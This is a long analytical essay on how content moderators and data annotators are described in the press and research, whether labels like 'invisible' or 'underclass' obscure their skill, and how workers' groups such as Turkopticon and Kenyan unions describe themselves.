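One Teleperformance document lists a worker's job as "Swahili customer service representative grade A" without explaining the grade. When hiring the worker, the company had said the job would only involve translating text. It turned out to be moderation and, as a "feel-good manager", training new staff.

A document from Sama describes the scope of another worker's job without using the words "content moderation", but it requires "high affinity and cultural awareness of political and social situations" in the market that the worker covers. Somebody at Sama therefore knew that the job needed local political knowledge, but neither the job title nor the salary reflected this. Tighanimine and colleagues see this as an example of how the industry systematically undervalues data work. Documents from four people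 can't show how common this is, but they are stronger evidence than an interview because the employers wrote them.

Other practices also kept the workers from getting credit for being good at their jobs. The annual review of the worker with the Sama document recorded a performance rating of 0 and a pay rise of 1,400 shillings. Companies promised bonuses for meeting targets that the contracts didn't specify. They often asked workers to train newcomers, which is a sign of seniority in many occupations, but these workers took it as a sign that the company could easily replace them.

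All of this can be explained without reference to journalists' choice of words. So can the testimony in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* that moderators can lose money for missing their targets even when the content was complex and unclear. The systems that measure their performance treat every decision as equally difficult, so moderators get no credit for hard judgments, whatever newspapers call the job.

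### A claim without a test

Pidoux and colleagues claim in a single sentence that labels do harm, and they don't test the claim. They don't identify an employer, client or official who thought less of moderators because of a label. The themes of their questionnaire didn't include how the press or academics describe the work, so readers can't tell whether the 81 respondents minded those descriptions.

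Timing also limits how much the labels can explain. Sama was already employing Malgwi as a moderator in 2019, four years before Time's investigation made Kenyan data workers widely known. Press labels used after 2023 can't have caused employment terms set before then, though they may have helped to preserve them. Pidoux and colleagues themselves think that outsourcing firms choose countries largely for their low labour costs, and greater esteem for moderators wouldn't by itself change that.

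They could reasonably reply that the project set out to document an industry for a union, and that their remark about labels is a warning to other researchers, with "can" and "inadvertently" to show that they aren't certain. Five of the authors have also had these words applied to people like themselves for years. Their testimony is good evidence of how the labels feel to the people they describe, but the argument about pay depends on what a purchasing manager in California thinks on reading them, and their testimony is much weaker evidence of that.

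An experiment could test that belief fairly cheaply. Researchers could give managers the same moderator's CV and one of two articles, identical except that one called the moderator part of an invisible underclass and the other described the decisions the job involves. They could then ask what salary each manager would offer. A third group would need to read an article with both the label and the decisions. If that group offered as much as the managers who read only about the decisions, the label itself would be harmless, and any harm from the first article would come from leaving out the decisions.

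### Moderators who use the same words

The paper itself uses some of this language. Its abstract describes moderators as "invisible to users", and one purpose of the map was to make an invisible industry visible. The paper also borrows a clear image of dirty work from a 2023 conference session on "digital apartheid", in which African workers "clean up the oil spill" at the expense of their own well-being. Richard Mathenge, one of the five union leaders, took part in that session.

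Leaders elsewhere in the movement do the same. The editors' letter in *Big Tech's Success*, which Oyange signed, describes the moderators' work as outsourced and "rendered invisible", and in the next sentence says that they "refuse to see themselves as victims" and take pride in having protected others. Joan Kinyua, whose Data Labelers Association campaigns for recognition, argues in her AI Now Institute interview that talk of "human capital" makes data workers invisible. She evidently doesn't think complaining about invisibility weakens her case.

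Much of this apparent inconsistency can be defended. "Rendered invisible" implies that somebody hid the workers, and "digital apartheid" describes a system, while "underclass" describes the people in it. The editors also call the work "critical" and write about the moderators' courage, so no reader of their letter could conclude that the moderators had nothing to offer. The map makes companies visible by showing where they operate and for whom, and it gives managers no new information about individual workers.

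Pidoux and colleagues have the strongest argument if they object to accounts that use the label without explaining the work. A writer could then call moderators invisible as long as the same piece explains what they know and decide. This is easier for writers than giving up the words, and it fits the way the union's own leaders write. It doesn't help much with headlines, which rarely have room for the explanation.

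### Resilience and availability as competences

Anyone who wants writers to describe competence has to specify which competences. Pidoux and colleagues discuss two that employers fail to recognise. One is mental resilience, which moderators in a 2025 study by Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir and colleagues called "crucial expertise". The other is availability at any hour. Pidoux and colleagues cite research on service workers in France to argue that availability demonstrates commitment and the ability to adapt to several tasks, take initiative and accept responsibility.

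Resilience is arguably a skill. A moderator who has just watched a killing has to judge the next post accurately, and many people couldn't. Experienced moderators may also learn techniques that newcomers lack, and these could be taught.

If resilience is treated as a competence, a moderator who develops post-traumatic stress may look incompetent when she is injured. An outsourcing firm could select applicants for toughness, pay them slightly more and spend less on counselling. A company being sued by moderators over psychological harm could argue that they lacked a skill the job required. In the survey, 54 people reported emotional stress, and nothing suggests that they were worse at moderation than the few who didn't.

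Pidoux and colleagues would reject that use of their argument. They state that moderation causes serious mental health problems and count inadequate psychological support among the industry's faults. People admire firefighters for their courage and still expect the fire service to provide breathing apparatus. By the same reasoning, an employer who valued moderators' resilience would give them the rest and care needed to maintain it. This is a fair answer as long as the care comes with the praise, but employers can save money by offering praise alone.

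Availability is harder to defend. Sama's contracts required people to work whichever shift the company assigned, and to give the job their attention at "such other times as may be necessary" for no extra pay. When offices were short of staff, workers had to stay until they had finished all the tasks, sometimes after public transport had stopped for the night. Tighanimine and colleagues, all seven of whom also wrote the mapping paper, describe this "permanent availability" as a form of employer control that prevents workers from planning their lives. It is hard to see how it could also be a competence. A worker who can't refuse a night shift shows little initiative by working it, and a colleague who can't work nights because she has a small child at home is no less skilled.

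The best reply is that Pidoux and colleagues call availability "problematic" and want employers to pay for it. Many hospitals pay doctors for being on call. If Sama had to pay for every hour it kept workers waiting, it would have a reason to keep fewer of them waiting. That is a good argument for on-call pay, but it doesn't require anyone to treat availability as a skill. Electricians charge more for working on Sundays, even though the work takes no more skill than on other days. Moderators could demand compensation for bad hours on the same basis and use the word "competence" only for their judgment.

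### Skills that pass as natural

Pidoux and colleagues could still answer that employers have often denied that workers' abilities were skills when it suited them. The feminist scholars Diane Elson and Ruth Pearson described an example in "Nimble Fingers Make Cheap Workers" (1981), which examined factories in poor countries that hired young women to sew clothes and assemble electronics for export. Managers said that women were naturally nimble-fingered and patient. Elson and Pearson pointed out that many of the women had learned to sew at home as girls. Employers did not pay for this training, and because it took place in the family, without a school or a certificate, they could attribute the result to nature and classify the jobs as unskilled or semi-skilled.

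The sociologist Danièle Kergoat reached a similar conclusion about French factory women in *Les ouvrières* (1982). On this account, people often judge how easy a job is and set its wage based on who does it, rather than by examining the work. Dexterity that would count as a qualification in a man counts as temperament in a woman.

Moderators acquire much of their knowledge in the same way. A woman who grew up in Nairobi knows Swahili slang, remembers past elections, and can tell when a joke about another community is an insult. The outsourcing firm didn't teach her any of this, so it can treat her knowledge as a fact about where she comes from. The Sama document, for example, demanded cultural awareness but attached no pay to it. The best reason for Pidoux and colleagues to call resilience a competence also comes from *Nimble Fingers*. Managers who assume that people from hard places are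 naturally tough will see no need to pay for toughness or to ask what toll it takes on them.

Even a recognized skill may not raise wages if many people have it. Millions of people speak Swahili, so an employer could admit that the language takes years to learn and still find plenty of applicants at the old wage. The moderator has a better claim to skill in applying a foreign company's rules to a Swahili post they didn't anticipate, and reaching the same decision a careful colleague would. Growing up in Nairobi isn't enough to learn this, but employers could teach and test it, and a worker could put the result on a CV.

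The feminist argument also depends on the invisibility of years of learning at home. The term "invisible training" implies that a worker has been trained and that someone other than her employer provided the training, whereas "invisible worker" doesn't indicate what she can do.

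## The case that workers should choose their own labels

The moderators who edited *Big Tech's Success* could call their own work invisible with little risk because they also decided what else went on the page, whereas a moderator in a newspaper photograph doesn't write the caption. Some organisers and researchers conclude that who chooses the word matters more than which word they choose. Raval asked to whom data work is invisible, and these organisers and researchers would also ask who is describing it and whether the workers can object.

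Many data workers aren't allowed to describe their work. Milagros Miceli and Adio Dinika, who help to run the Data Workers' Inquiry, report that one worker's confidentiality agreement stopped her from explaining her job even to her psychotherapist. She had to say "I work for a call centre", so her employer had in effect chosen her label, and the counselling didn't help her.

### Turkopticon and its rescuers

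Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who call themselves Turkers, have been trying for more than a decade to speak for themselves. In 2008 Lilly Irani and Six Silberman posted a task there asking Turkers to imagine a bill of rights. The answers conflicted, but some complaints recurred, including low pay, late pay and clients who rejected work for no apparent reason. In 2009 the two launched Turkopticon, a free browser add-on that shows Turkers one another's reviews of a client while they choose tasks.

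Turkopticon became a standard tool. Irani and Silberman (2016), in *Stories We Tell About Labor*, counted 287,000 reviews of 42,000 clients and about 20,000 visitors a month. Irani (2025), in *Turkopticon*, writes that 20,000 workers a month used the tool "to write reviews" at its peak, but most of the visitors probably only read reviews.

The press also took up the story, publishing fifteen articles between 2009 and 2015 with headlines such as "Mechanical Turk: Amazon's New Underclass" and "Union 2.0". Turkers followed the coverage on their forums and noticed that the articles shared a plot, in which technologists had created a digital sweatshop and other technologists had come to fix it. Irani and Silberman, who disliked being presented as the saviours, call this the "design savior complex".

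The plot left out what Turkers had built. In 2013 the founders discovered that a Turker known as Miku had been running a copy of Turkopticon for when their own server slowed down. Many Turkers already knew about it. Another Turker, Tjololo, had written a program that inserted Turkopticon's reviews into forum posts, so people could discuss a task and check the client in the same place.

Kristy Milland, who ran the forum TurkerNation, saw a more practical problem. Journalists had reported that Turkers made $1 to $2 an hour, hoping to shock their readers. Some readers treated it as a price list. According to Milland, new clients arrived expecting to hire people for next to nothing. (The figures had come from Irani and Silberman's own informal surveys.)

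Milland's account is better evidence that sympathetic coverage can hurt workers than Pidoux and colleagues offer, because Milland could see which clients arrived. But it is one person's observation, and it doesn't include how many new clients there were or what they paid. It also doesn't show that the word "sweatshop" caused the harm, because a respectful article about skilled Turkers that mentioned the same pay might have attracted the same clients looking for cheap labor.

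Irani and Silberman responded by getting workers heard directly, which didn't require banning any words. They refused to help journalists who wouldn't interview workers. When a university course invited them to explain ethical practice on Mechanical Turk, they sent the organiser to Rochelle LaPlante, a Turker who moderated a forum. They also turned down a start-up that wanted to buy Turkopticon, because much of its value lay in reviews that Turkers had written.

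### Workers take over Turkopticon

By 2019 Irani was also complaining that ten years of reviews had helped Turkers avoid bad clients but had not led them to organise against the rules that let those clients operate. She added that Amazon had left the rules alone while volunteers dealt with the consequences.

She found a grant and invited everyone who had ever contributed to Turkopticon to a series of workshops. Forty Turkers took part. They decided to spend the money on training Turkers and their allies rather than on hiring a professional organiser. From then on, only Turkers could vote on key decisions. Their mission statement said they wanted to make Mechanical Turk work "a good job", and they let workers decide what "good" meant.

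Turkers found it harder to run the software themselves. Irani tried teaching two of them to code, but the system would have taken years to learn. Volunteer engineers from the Tech Workers Coalition now maintain it and take direction from the Turkers.

The description also changed when a worker wrote it. Sherry Stanley, the first Turker to become lead organiser, introduced herself to better-paid technology workers in 2021 by pointing out that their employers "probably" hired people like her. She wrote that she lived on a farm in West Virginia with chickens, and "I help build tech". She said she had started Turking because the local coal industry was in decline, she had no transport and she couldn't pay her bills. She combined this account of hardship with a claim to credit, and asked readers for money so that Turkers could afford time off to organise.

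The new committee surveyed Turkers in 2020 to find a problem that nearly all of them wanted to fix, and chose mass rejections. On Mechanical Turk, a client who rejects a task keeps the answer and doesn't pay. Each rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, the percentage of tasks that clients have accepted, and a low rating shuts the worker out of other jobs. Stanley once did about 80 simple tasks for a client who rejected them all. That many rejections would lower the rating of a newcomer with 200 accepted tasks from 100 percent to about 71 percent, while a veteran with 100,000 would stay above 99.9 percent.

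In its petition, the committee asked Amazon to limit how many rejections from one client could count against a worker, suggesting ten a day, and to consult the worker forums. It conceded that "there are bad workers" and that clients needed some way to refuse their work. A few thousand people signed. The organisers then met with Amazon and brought along a Turker whose rating had fallen so far that she could no longer work on the platform. According to Krista Pawlowski, one of the organisers, Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair but said it couldn't remove them from workers' records.

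In 2022 a client called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks because of an error in its own code. Amazon acknowledged the mistake six months later but refused to compensate anyone. After three years, the campaign had won neither of its demands.

This counts against the view that who speaks matters most. The Turkers chose their own words, presented themselves as good workers who cared about quality, and had a strong case, which Amazon partly accepted. But they had no way to penalize Amazon for refusing. American law treats them as independent contractors, so they could face an antitrust case if they agreed on prices together. Unionized employees with the same arguments could at least have threatened to strike.

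Irani can reply that workers have to speak together before they can have any power, and the campaign brought the organisers closer to other Turkers and to allies. The organisers also have a working relationship with Amazon. They send it a weekly report on bad clients, and it reinstates workers it has suspended by mistake when they ask. This helps Turkers, though it looks a lot like the free repair work that Irani was tired of in 2019.

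### Workers as researchers

The Data Workers' Inquiry applies the same idea to research. It is named after a list of 100 questions that Marx addressed to French workers in 1880 because he believed only they could fully describe their conditions. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues report in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that 25 data workers took part between 2023 and 2025 and produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts and written reports.

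Each worker chose a question, interviewed or surveyed colleagues, picked a format and kept ownership of the result. The project paid for 50 to 70 hours at €35 an hour, the wage of an entry-level researcher in Germany. Academics gave training and advice, and local lawyers checked each piece before publication.

At least some content moderators have raised the question of professional status themselves. Three moderators who worked on Meta's platforms for the outsourcing firm Telus in Germany rewrote Marx's questionnaire to suit their jobs, and the topics they added included the professionalisation of content moderation. They made a podcast that named both companies, in breach of strict confidentiality agreements, so the producers distorted their voices. They also spoke German, because their accents in English might have identified them.

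But participants also chose bleak titles. Wilington Shitawa called a comic "Click Captives", and Roukaya al-Hammada's report on Syrian refugees is titled "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks". Botlhokwa Ranta's zine about women at Sama appears in the academics' paper as "The Unknown Women of Content Moderation", but the Data Workers' Inquiry website lists it as "The African Women of Content Moderation". The website's title identifies the women by where they work rather than by their obscurity. Miceli and Dinika insist that the project produced testimony from "agents of change" and "not victim narratives", though they begin the same article with the phrase "an invisible workforce".

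The academics acknowledge their own influence. They helped Ranta structure her material and brought in a copyeditor, and they worry that each intervention could dilute a worker's voice. They recruited only people already involved in organising, partly because those people knew how to handle the risks. Even so, one participant supported free-market policies and criticised socialism, which made the team wonder whether it had assumed that workers shared its politics.

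In the online magazine Bot Populi, another of the project's core researchers accuses academics of starting to "fetishize" workers' perspectives by citing them to support reforms that the workers may not want. Conferences also kept inviting the researchers, rather than the workers, to talk about workers' struggles.

### Fraser's objection and Honneth's reply

"Showing the creativity is not enough", Irani and Silberman write, because it doesn't explain why the money goes to somebody else. Nancy Fraser makes a general version of this objection to Honneth, most fully in their book-length debate, *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003).

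Fraser distinguishes injustice in how a society distributes resources from injustice in how it ranks people. Her test for both is "participatory parity", which means that everyone can take part in social life as a peer. This requires that people have enough money to be independent and that institutions don't treat them as inferior. Esteem doesn't give people that money. In Fraser's example, a skilled white man loses his factory job after a speculative corporate merger, which can happen even if nobody despises him or his work.

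Annotators can be in the same position. In March 2024 Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries, and Mophat Okinyi investigated the closures for the Data Workers' Inquiry. Those annotators would have lost their income even if the public had admired them. Fraser also warns that struggles over esteem can crowd out demands for money, and praising data workers costs a technology company less than raising their pay.

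She accepts that recognition matters, but defines it by rules rather than feelings. In her account, people suffer misrecognition when institutions give them a lower standing than others, whether or not it hurts their self-esteem. The Turkers' petition fits this account well because they objected to a rule that let a client's mistake cut them off from work. A new rule would have protected both their income and their standing without requiring Amazon to think more highly of them.

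Honneth replies that Fraser is wrong to separate pay from recognition as she does. What a society pays for depends on what it counts as an achievement, so a dispute about wages is already a dispute about whose contribution matters. On this view, annotators are badly paid partly because people have decided that annotation hardly counts as a contribution.

Honneth explains why Sama could demand political and cultural knowledge in a contract without paying for it, which Fraser's factory example doesn't. Fraser answers that wages also depend on labour supply, profits and bargaining power, and a client's opinion of annotators changes none of these. Neither philosopher gives workers reason to expect that a kinder label alone will raise their pay.

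### What workers call themselves

In 2014 Milland organised a campaign in which Turkers wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. In her own letter she wrote, "I am a human being, not an algorithm", and called herself skilled. The campaigners wanted Amazon to stop selling Turkers as cheap labour and to let them represent themselves to clients. The Atlantic and the Financial Times covered the campaign, and this time the organisers in the coverage were Turkers. Milland was protesting against a form of invisibility, but she criticised how Amazon presented Turkers and didn't suggest that anything was wrong with them.

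Ten years later, 97 data workers in Kenya used much stronger language in an open letter to President Joe Biden. "Our working conditions amount to modern day slavery", they wrote in May 2024, during the Kenyan president's state visit to Washington. They wanted the American government to stop its technology companies from abusing African workers. The phrase is an exaggeration if it means that somebody owned them, but they had only a few days to get a busy politician's attention, and slavery is a wrong that governments are supposed to stop, whatever the victim's qualifications.

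The union Communications Workers of America titled its 2025 study *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which recalls Gray and Suri's "ghost work". The union's Alphabet Workers Union and a nonprofit, TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, interviewed 15, and addressed the findings to policymakers. They reported that a quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance, and demanded that companies treat data workers as "skilled workers" and let them organise without fear of breaking confidentiality agreements. Whoever chose the title evidently didn't expect the word "ghost" to undermine the claim that these workers are skilled.

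In *Organizing Across Borders*, Kinyua recalls that Kenya's Data Labelers Association launched in February 2025 under a more cheerful theme, "Empowering the People Powering AI". The association wanted to tell the world that people do the work behind AI, which she calls "invisible labor" in the same passage. It also wanted legal protection and better conditions. Outside organisations, including Turkopticon, helped pay for the launch, and the Data Workers' Inquiry team helped draft the invitations and flyers, so it is hard to say exactly who chose the wording.

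It is also unclear who coined the phrase "African Intelligence". Koebler (2026) reports on the association for the American technology site 404 Media under the headline *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, and the quotation marks suggest that somebody said it to him. The phrase reworks "AI" as a claim to credit for Africans. The association demanded practical changes, including better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements.

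At an event in Nairobi where the association signed up new members, a speaker named Angela used much darker words. She compared technology companies to the British company that once ruled the region, and told the data labellers, "we are at the bottom of the bottom". She was speaking to other workers, who already knew what they could do, and she wanted them to join a wider struggle. An employer who heard only her "bottom of the bottom" remark might conclude that the workers had little skill.

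Joan Kinyua's objection to "human capital" shows how easily editors' words can get into a worker's interview. The phrase appears in the introduction and a heading, which editors at the AI Now Institute wrote for a series aimed at the 2026 AI summit in India. In her published answers, Kinyua complains about talk of "reskilling, upskilling" that is really about engineers. She says that companies treat labelling as an entry-level or transitional job, never as a "real" one, although people have been doing it for ten years. She prefers to call the workers "the people who are powering artificial intelligence".

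Kinyua also says that she would "cut this invisibility", because she and the companies that use her work don't know each other. She wants to know which company she is working for and what it is building, and perhaps to suggest improvements. She uses "invisibility" as part of a demand to be consulted as an expert would be. She also wants normal hours, medical cover and protection against arbitrary account closures.

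Data Workers United, the newest organisation, has a neutral name. Workers from several countries founded it with the Distributed AI Research Institute and Superrr, a Berlin organisation. More than a hundred people attended its first online meeting in late November 2026. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) quotes an American data worker at the meeting as saying "We are the intelligence, but we are invisible" (translated from German). She added that people wrongly assume data workers are badly educated. The group plans to offer training and help with labour disputes, and hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

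Its money comes from a philanthropy in the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam. The Turkopticon committee asks technology workers for regular donations to depend less on philanthropists. Organisers who need another grant may be careful about their language, even if the funder doesn't control what people say at a meeting.

### Do workers reject labels of hardship?

Most of these workers repeatedly call their own work invisible, and some describe it much more harshly. Richard Mathenge, a founder of the African Content Moderators Union and one of Pidoux's co-authors, says that companies leave workers "used and dumped", but he sees no contradiction between describing this damage and asking for a career. In *Data Workers Organizing*, he says that "without us, there is no AI" and calls for living wages, training with educational institutions and chances of promotion.

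The examples better support a narrower claim, that workers mostly use harsh words for how companies treat them and plain occupational words for who they are. Their organisations have names like the African Content Moderators Union and the Data Labelers Association. This makes sense, because a slogan has to catch strangers' attention, while a member might have to put the organisation's name on a CV. Nobody quoted here calls data workers an underclass or their job dirty work. Angela's "bottom of the bottom" comes closest, but she was describing their position in a supply chain.

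That gives Pidoux and colleagues some support. Workers who speak for themselves also usually mention what they can do, which supports them too. But the narrower claim can't justify asking journalists to avoid "invisible". Workers seem to like that word more than some of the academics who defend them do.

The workers also disagree about the neutral names. Miceli and colleagues found that some moderators in Kenya considered themselves tech workers, while moderators in Germany argued that they were data workers because their decisions train AI. A group of labellers on gig platforms didn't want to share a category with moderators, who they thought were better protected. Workers campaigning for professional status would have to agree on which profession they belong to.

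All these descriptions come from people who organise, write or speak in public. In *Human-centered computing and the future of work*, Silberman distinguishes casual or transient platform workers from those he calls professionals. Someone who labels images for a month to buy Christmas presents may not care what the job is called. Others may dislike the organisers' politics. Irani and Silberman read forum threads in which Turkers complained that unions take decisions out of workers' hands. Arguments about what Turkers could fairly expect sometimes became bitter enough to be called "mega-drama", which was one reason the Turkopticon committee took up mass rejections first rather than a minimum wage.

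Irani argues that spokespeople should be accountable. She reports that Turkers resent social scientists who speak for them, as well as "entrepreneurial but unorganized" Turkers who do the same. The committee tries to earn its authority through surveys, weekly meetings and open forums. Accountability is a reasonable standard, and few journalists or academics meet it. However, the forty people in Irani's workshops may not represent the thousands who use the site.

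Honneth made a similar objection to Fraser's approach. He thought she relied too much on movements that had already won public attention, and so risked overlooking people who suffered without an organisation to represent them. A refugee who annotates at night and has never heard of the Data Labelers Association could be overlooked in the same way. She might find "modern day slavery" accurate, or she might be mortified if her children read it. Turkopticon's 2020 survey asked Turkers which problems they most wanted to fix. A similar survey, sent well beyond the organisations' members, could ask data workers what they want other people to call them.

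## Is data work skilled, and do the labels hide the skill?

Pidoux and colleagues think data work is skilled and that labels of hardship can hide the skill. Most writers who call the work invisible would agree that it is skilled, but they blame companies for hiding this. Some companies appear to think the work takes little skill. Fasica Gebrekidan moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi until a mass layoff in January 2023. In her 2024 report for the Data Workers' Inquiry, she wrote that companies deliberately fragment the work and insist that it is "easy". Asking data workers what they want to be called would not establish whether their work is skilled.

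### What counts as skill

People disagree about whether data work is skilled partly because they use the word "skilled" in different ways. They may call a worker skilled because she has a degree, whether or not the job uses it. They may call a task skilled because most people would get it wrong, or because it takes a long time to learn. Employers tend to call a job skilled when they have agreed to pay extra for it.

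A worker can be skilled by one of these standards and unskilled by another. WageIndicator Foundation's *Ghostwork*, an interview with the researcher Claartje ter Hoeven, mentions a neuroscientist who had to leave her university because of a medical condition and now earns money from data work. She is highly educated, but her tasks are not necessarily difficult.

Pay is the least reliable measure of skill, because employers also base it on who does the job and where. Elson and Pearson showed this for women factory workers whose sewing skill was taken for a natural gift. Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon (2025), in *Everybody knows what a pothole is*, recount a similar history of calculating machines. From the mid-nineteenth century, employers hired unmarried women, at lower pay than men, to enter numbers, pull levers and check results. The work was tedious but needed constant attention. The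 machines hardly reduced the amount of human labour, but they lowered its reputation, because people stopped thinking of calculation as intelligent work and saw only mathematicians' work that way.

The vendor Scale AI pays people who rate chatbot answers partly by the expertise a project requires and partly by the regional cost of living, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a large collection of such ratings. Two equally skilled raters in Nairobi and New York could therefore earn different amounts for the same work, so lower pay does not necessarily mean less skill.

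### What the workers' degrees show

Many data workers in Europe are highly educated. For *Lost in the crowd?* (2023), Morgan, van Zoonen and ter Hoeven surveyed workers on six microwork platforms in late 2021. They offered the questionnaire as a paid task and also hid it inside image-labelling and other tasks to reach a more varied group. Of the 5,239 people in the final sample, about 65 percent reported a college degree or higher, including 27.7 percent with a master's degree and 2.1 percent with a doctorate. Only 2.4 percent had not finished high school.

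The questionnaire was in English and more than half of the respondents lived in Germany, Italy or Spain, so it probably favoured educated people. Respondents averaged only 11 hours of platform work a week and got about 17 percent of their income from it, so many had studied for some other occupation. Like the union leaders' degrees, the figures are evidence against Myrdal's picture of an underclass without schooling, but they don't show that the tasks require a master's degree.

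Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* asked 3,830 online platform workers in 15 countries whether their skills matched their tasks. Just over half said they did, a quarter said they lacked skills they needed, and a fifth said they could have handled more demanding work. Business consultants and online teachers, rather than people who did microtasks, reported the most unused skill. The sample was not random and consisted mainly of people selling professional services, so the results are weak evidence about annotators, but they suggest that small tasks don't always waste a worker's abilities.

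Some Indian annotation firms required degrees that annotators didn't use on the job. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 annotators in India, 10 people who managed annotation projects and 12 who relied on the data. The interviews ended in July 2021, before ChatGPT, and most of the annotators worked on images for self-driving cars. All 25 had studied engineering or technology. A manager in Kenya said a degree was a quick way to find applicants who could read English instructions and use a computer. Firms also tested applicants on programming languages such as C and Java, but none of the annotators had needed to write code at work.

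The tests made the job look more technical, which was what many applicants wanted. More than half had come because of annotation's connection to AI, and they hoped to grow with the industry. One recalled an interviewer asking which self-driving cars he liked. Once they joined, however, they hardly heard AI mentioned in training, and they had little chance of promotion or of moving into a technical job.

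### A slur and a traffic light

Following a single decision makes it easier to judge how hard the work is. In an invented example, someone in Ethiopia writes during a war that "the Woyane on our street must be gone by Sunday", and another user reports the post.

The moderator first has to work out what "Woyane" means here. According to *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026), the word means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, but other people in Ethiopia and Eritrea may use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a political party, or for Tigrayans as a whole. The moderator therefore needs to know both the language and how the writer's community uses the word.

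A party might have an office on the street, but the writer may well mean the neighbours. "Gone" could mean voted out, driven out or killed. For context, the moderator would next want to see the writer's earlier posts and the replies, and to know whether militias are active in the town.

She can apply the platform's policy only after that. A rule against hateful conduct may protect an ethnic group but not a party, so her reading of one word can decide whether the rule applies. A rule against violent threats could cover both, but only if "gone" is a threat. She may have less than a minute to decide. If she wrongly removes the post, she silences a political complaint, but somebody may die if she wrongly leaves it up. In 2021, militiamen murdered Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor, after Facebook posts had called him a traitor and demanded his death.

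Drawing a box around a traffic light in a street photograph takes much less knowledge. Doing this accurately for nine hours takes concentration, but someone who has never seen the street can do it, and a colleague can tell at a glance whether the box is right.

Labelling images can be harder than it looks. Bennett and colleagues took their title from a remark by a team coordinator they call Amie about how easy it seems to recognise a pothole. Her firm's photographs came from Japan, where streets and potholes looked so different from those in Canada that her annotators kept arguing about them. Better instructions with Japanese examples could have settled many of these arguments. Examples can't permanently settle how to label "Woyane", because its meaning depends on the speaker, and any set of examples will become incomplete as people at war invent new insults.

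This comparison favours moderation because the post is unusually difficult. Ali notes that moderators don't typically need local expertise to recognise adult content, and much of what they review is ordinary spam. An expert would probably find only a few of the hundreds of decisions a moderator makes in a day difficult.

### Experts who disagreed

The best evidence on the difficult cases comes from "The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content", which Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir and colleagues presented in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to DAIR's summary, *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content*, they asked what moderators of content about the 2020–2022 Tigray war needed besides language skills, why experts disagreed, and what platforms did instead.

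*What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes a study in which seven people who knew the Tigray conflict well, including journalists and activists, spent four months labelling tweets from a collection of 5.5 million. Each week they reviewed 55 random tweets, using a codebook based on X's rules about hate and violence, then met to discuss their disagreements. The researchers also interviewed 15 moderators who worked for a large platform through an outsourcing firm.

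The seven experts disagreed on 71 percent of the posts at first and on 40 percent after discussion. The outsourcing firm settled disagreements by majority vote, but in the experiment 51 percent of the majority-vote labels differed from those the experts reached through discussion. Journalists were better at spotting misinformation and activists at recognising slurs, so nobody had all the expertise. Abdelkadir and colleagues identified eight kinds of expertise, including knowledge of dialects, cultural understanding, teamwork and familiarity with particular online networks.

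These results show that the task is hard, but it is less clear that discussion made the labels more accurate. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers. They point out that annotators can all agree and still be wrong. In some of the Tigray meetings, one person convinced the others, and that person may have been right or merely persuasive. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity, and only error clearly points to a lack of skill.

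The study also suggests that not all moderators are experts. Most of the seven experts weren't moderators. The moderators interviewed said that the outsourcing firm tested cultural awareness with questions about public figures and events, whose answers anyone could look up. When the firm was short of staff, they had to judge posts in languages or dialects they didn't know. The firm was to blame for that, but it means some moderators lacked the skill their job required.

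Experienced moderators have a better claim to a different skill, that of applying a long policy quickly and from memory. The experts had only three weeks to learn their codebook. The study didn't compare the two groups' accuracy on the same posts, which would have shown how much difference a moderator's experience makes.

### How long the work takes to learn

Image annotation in India was not very skilled, judging by training time. Most firms that Wang and colleagues studied gave new annotators about two weeks of orientation, and two gave three or four weeks. Firms also gave a few days of training before each project, though those in a hurry sometimes skipped it. One annotator with four years' experience liked the job because it was easy and required only basic computer knowledge.

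The training missed some of what good annotators knew. One had learned to look through a whole folder before tagging the first image, and then to scan each picture from one side to the other. He said this reduced his mistakes. Another spent two weeks working out the software's keyboard shortcuts, which made him much faster. People who joined a project late learned by sitting beside a colleague. A firm that replaces its annotators every year loses some of this know-how, but nobody suggested that it took years to acquire.

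Firms may have valued annotators' skill more than they admitted. An experienced annotator said she had trouble finding work because employers preferred new graduates, who were cheaper. But her current employer had hired experienced people for a project that lasted only two months. If she is right, the firm knew that experience saved time but didn't want to pay for it over a longer period.

An annotator's skill can also go out of date before anyone notices it. Amie told Bennett and colleagues that engineers changed the instructions every two weeks, when annotators had only just mastered the old ones. A good annotator's skill may therefore be picking up new rules quickly, which is hard to describe on a certificate.

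### Rating what language models write

The work has changed since the interviews in India. Harvey and colleagues distinguish labelling from evaluation, such as choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and from production, such as writing a caption. Choosing between two answers or writing a better one usually leaves more to the worker's judgment than drawing a box around an object in an image.

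At least one AI company selected early raters for their judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic researchers said they chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. The researchers let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), more than 70 percent of these workers had an undergraduate or master's education. The researchers looked for ability in these workers even though they used the humble label "crowdworkers" for them.

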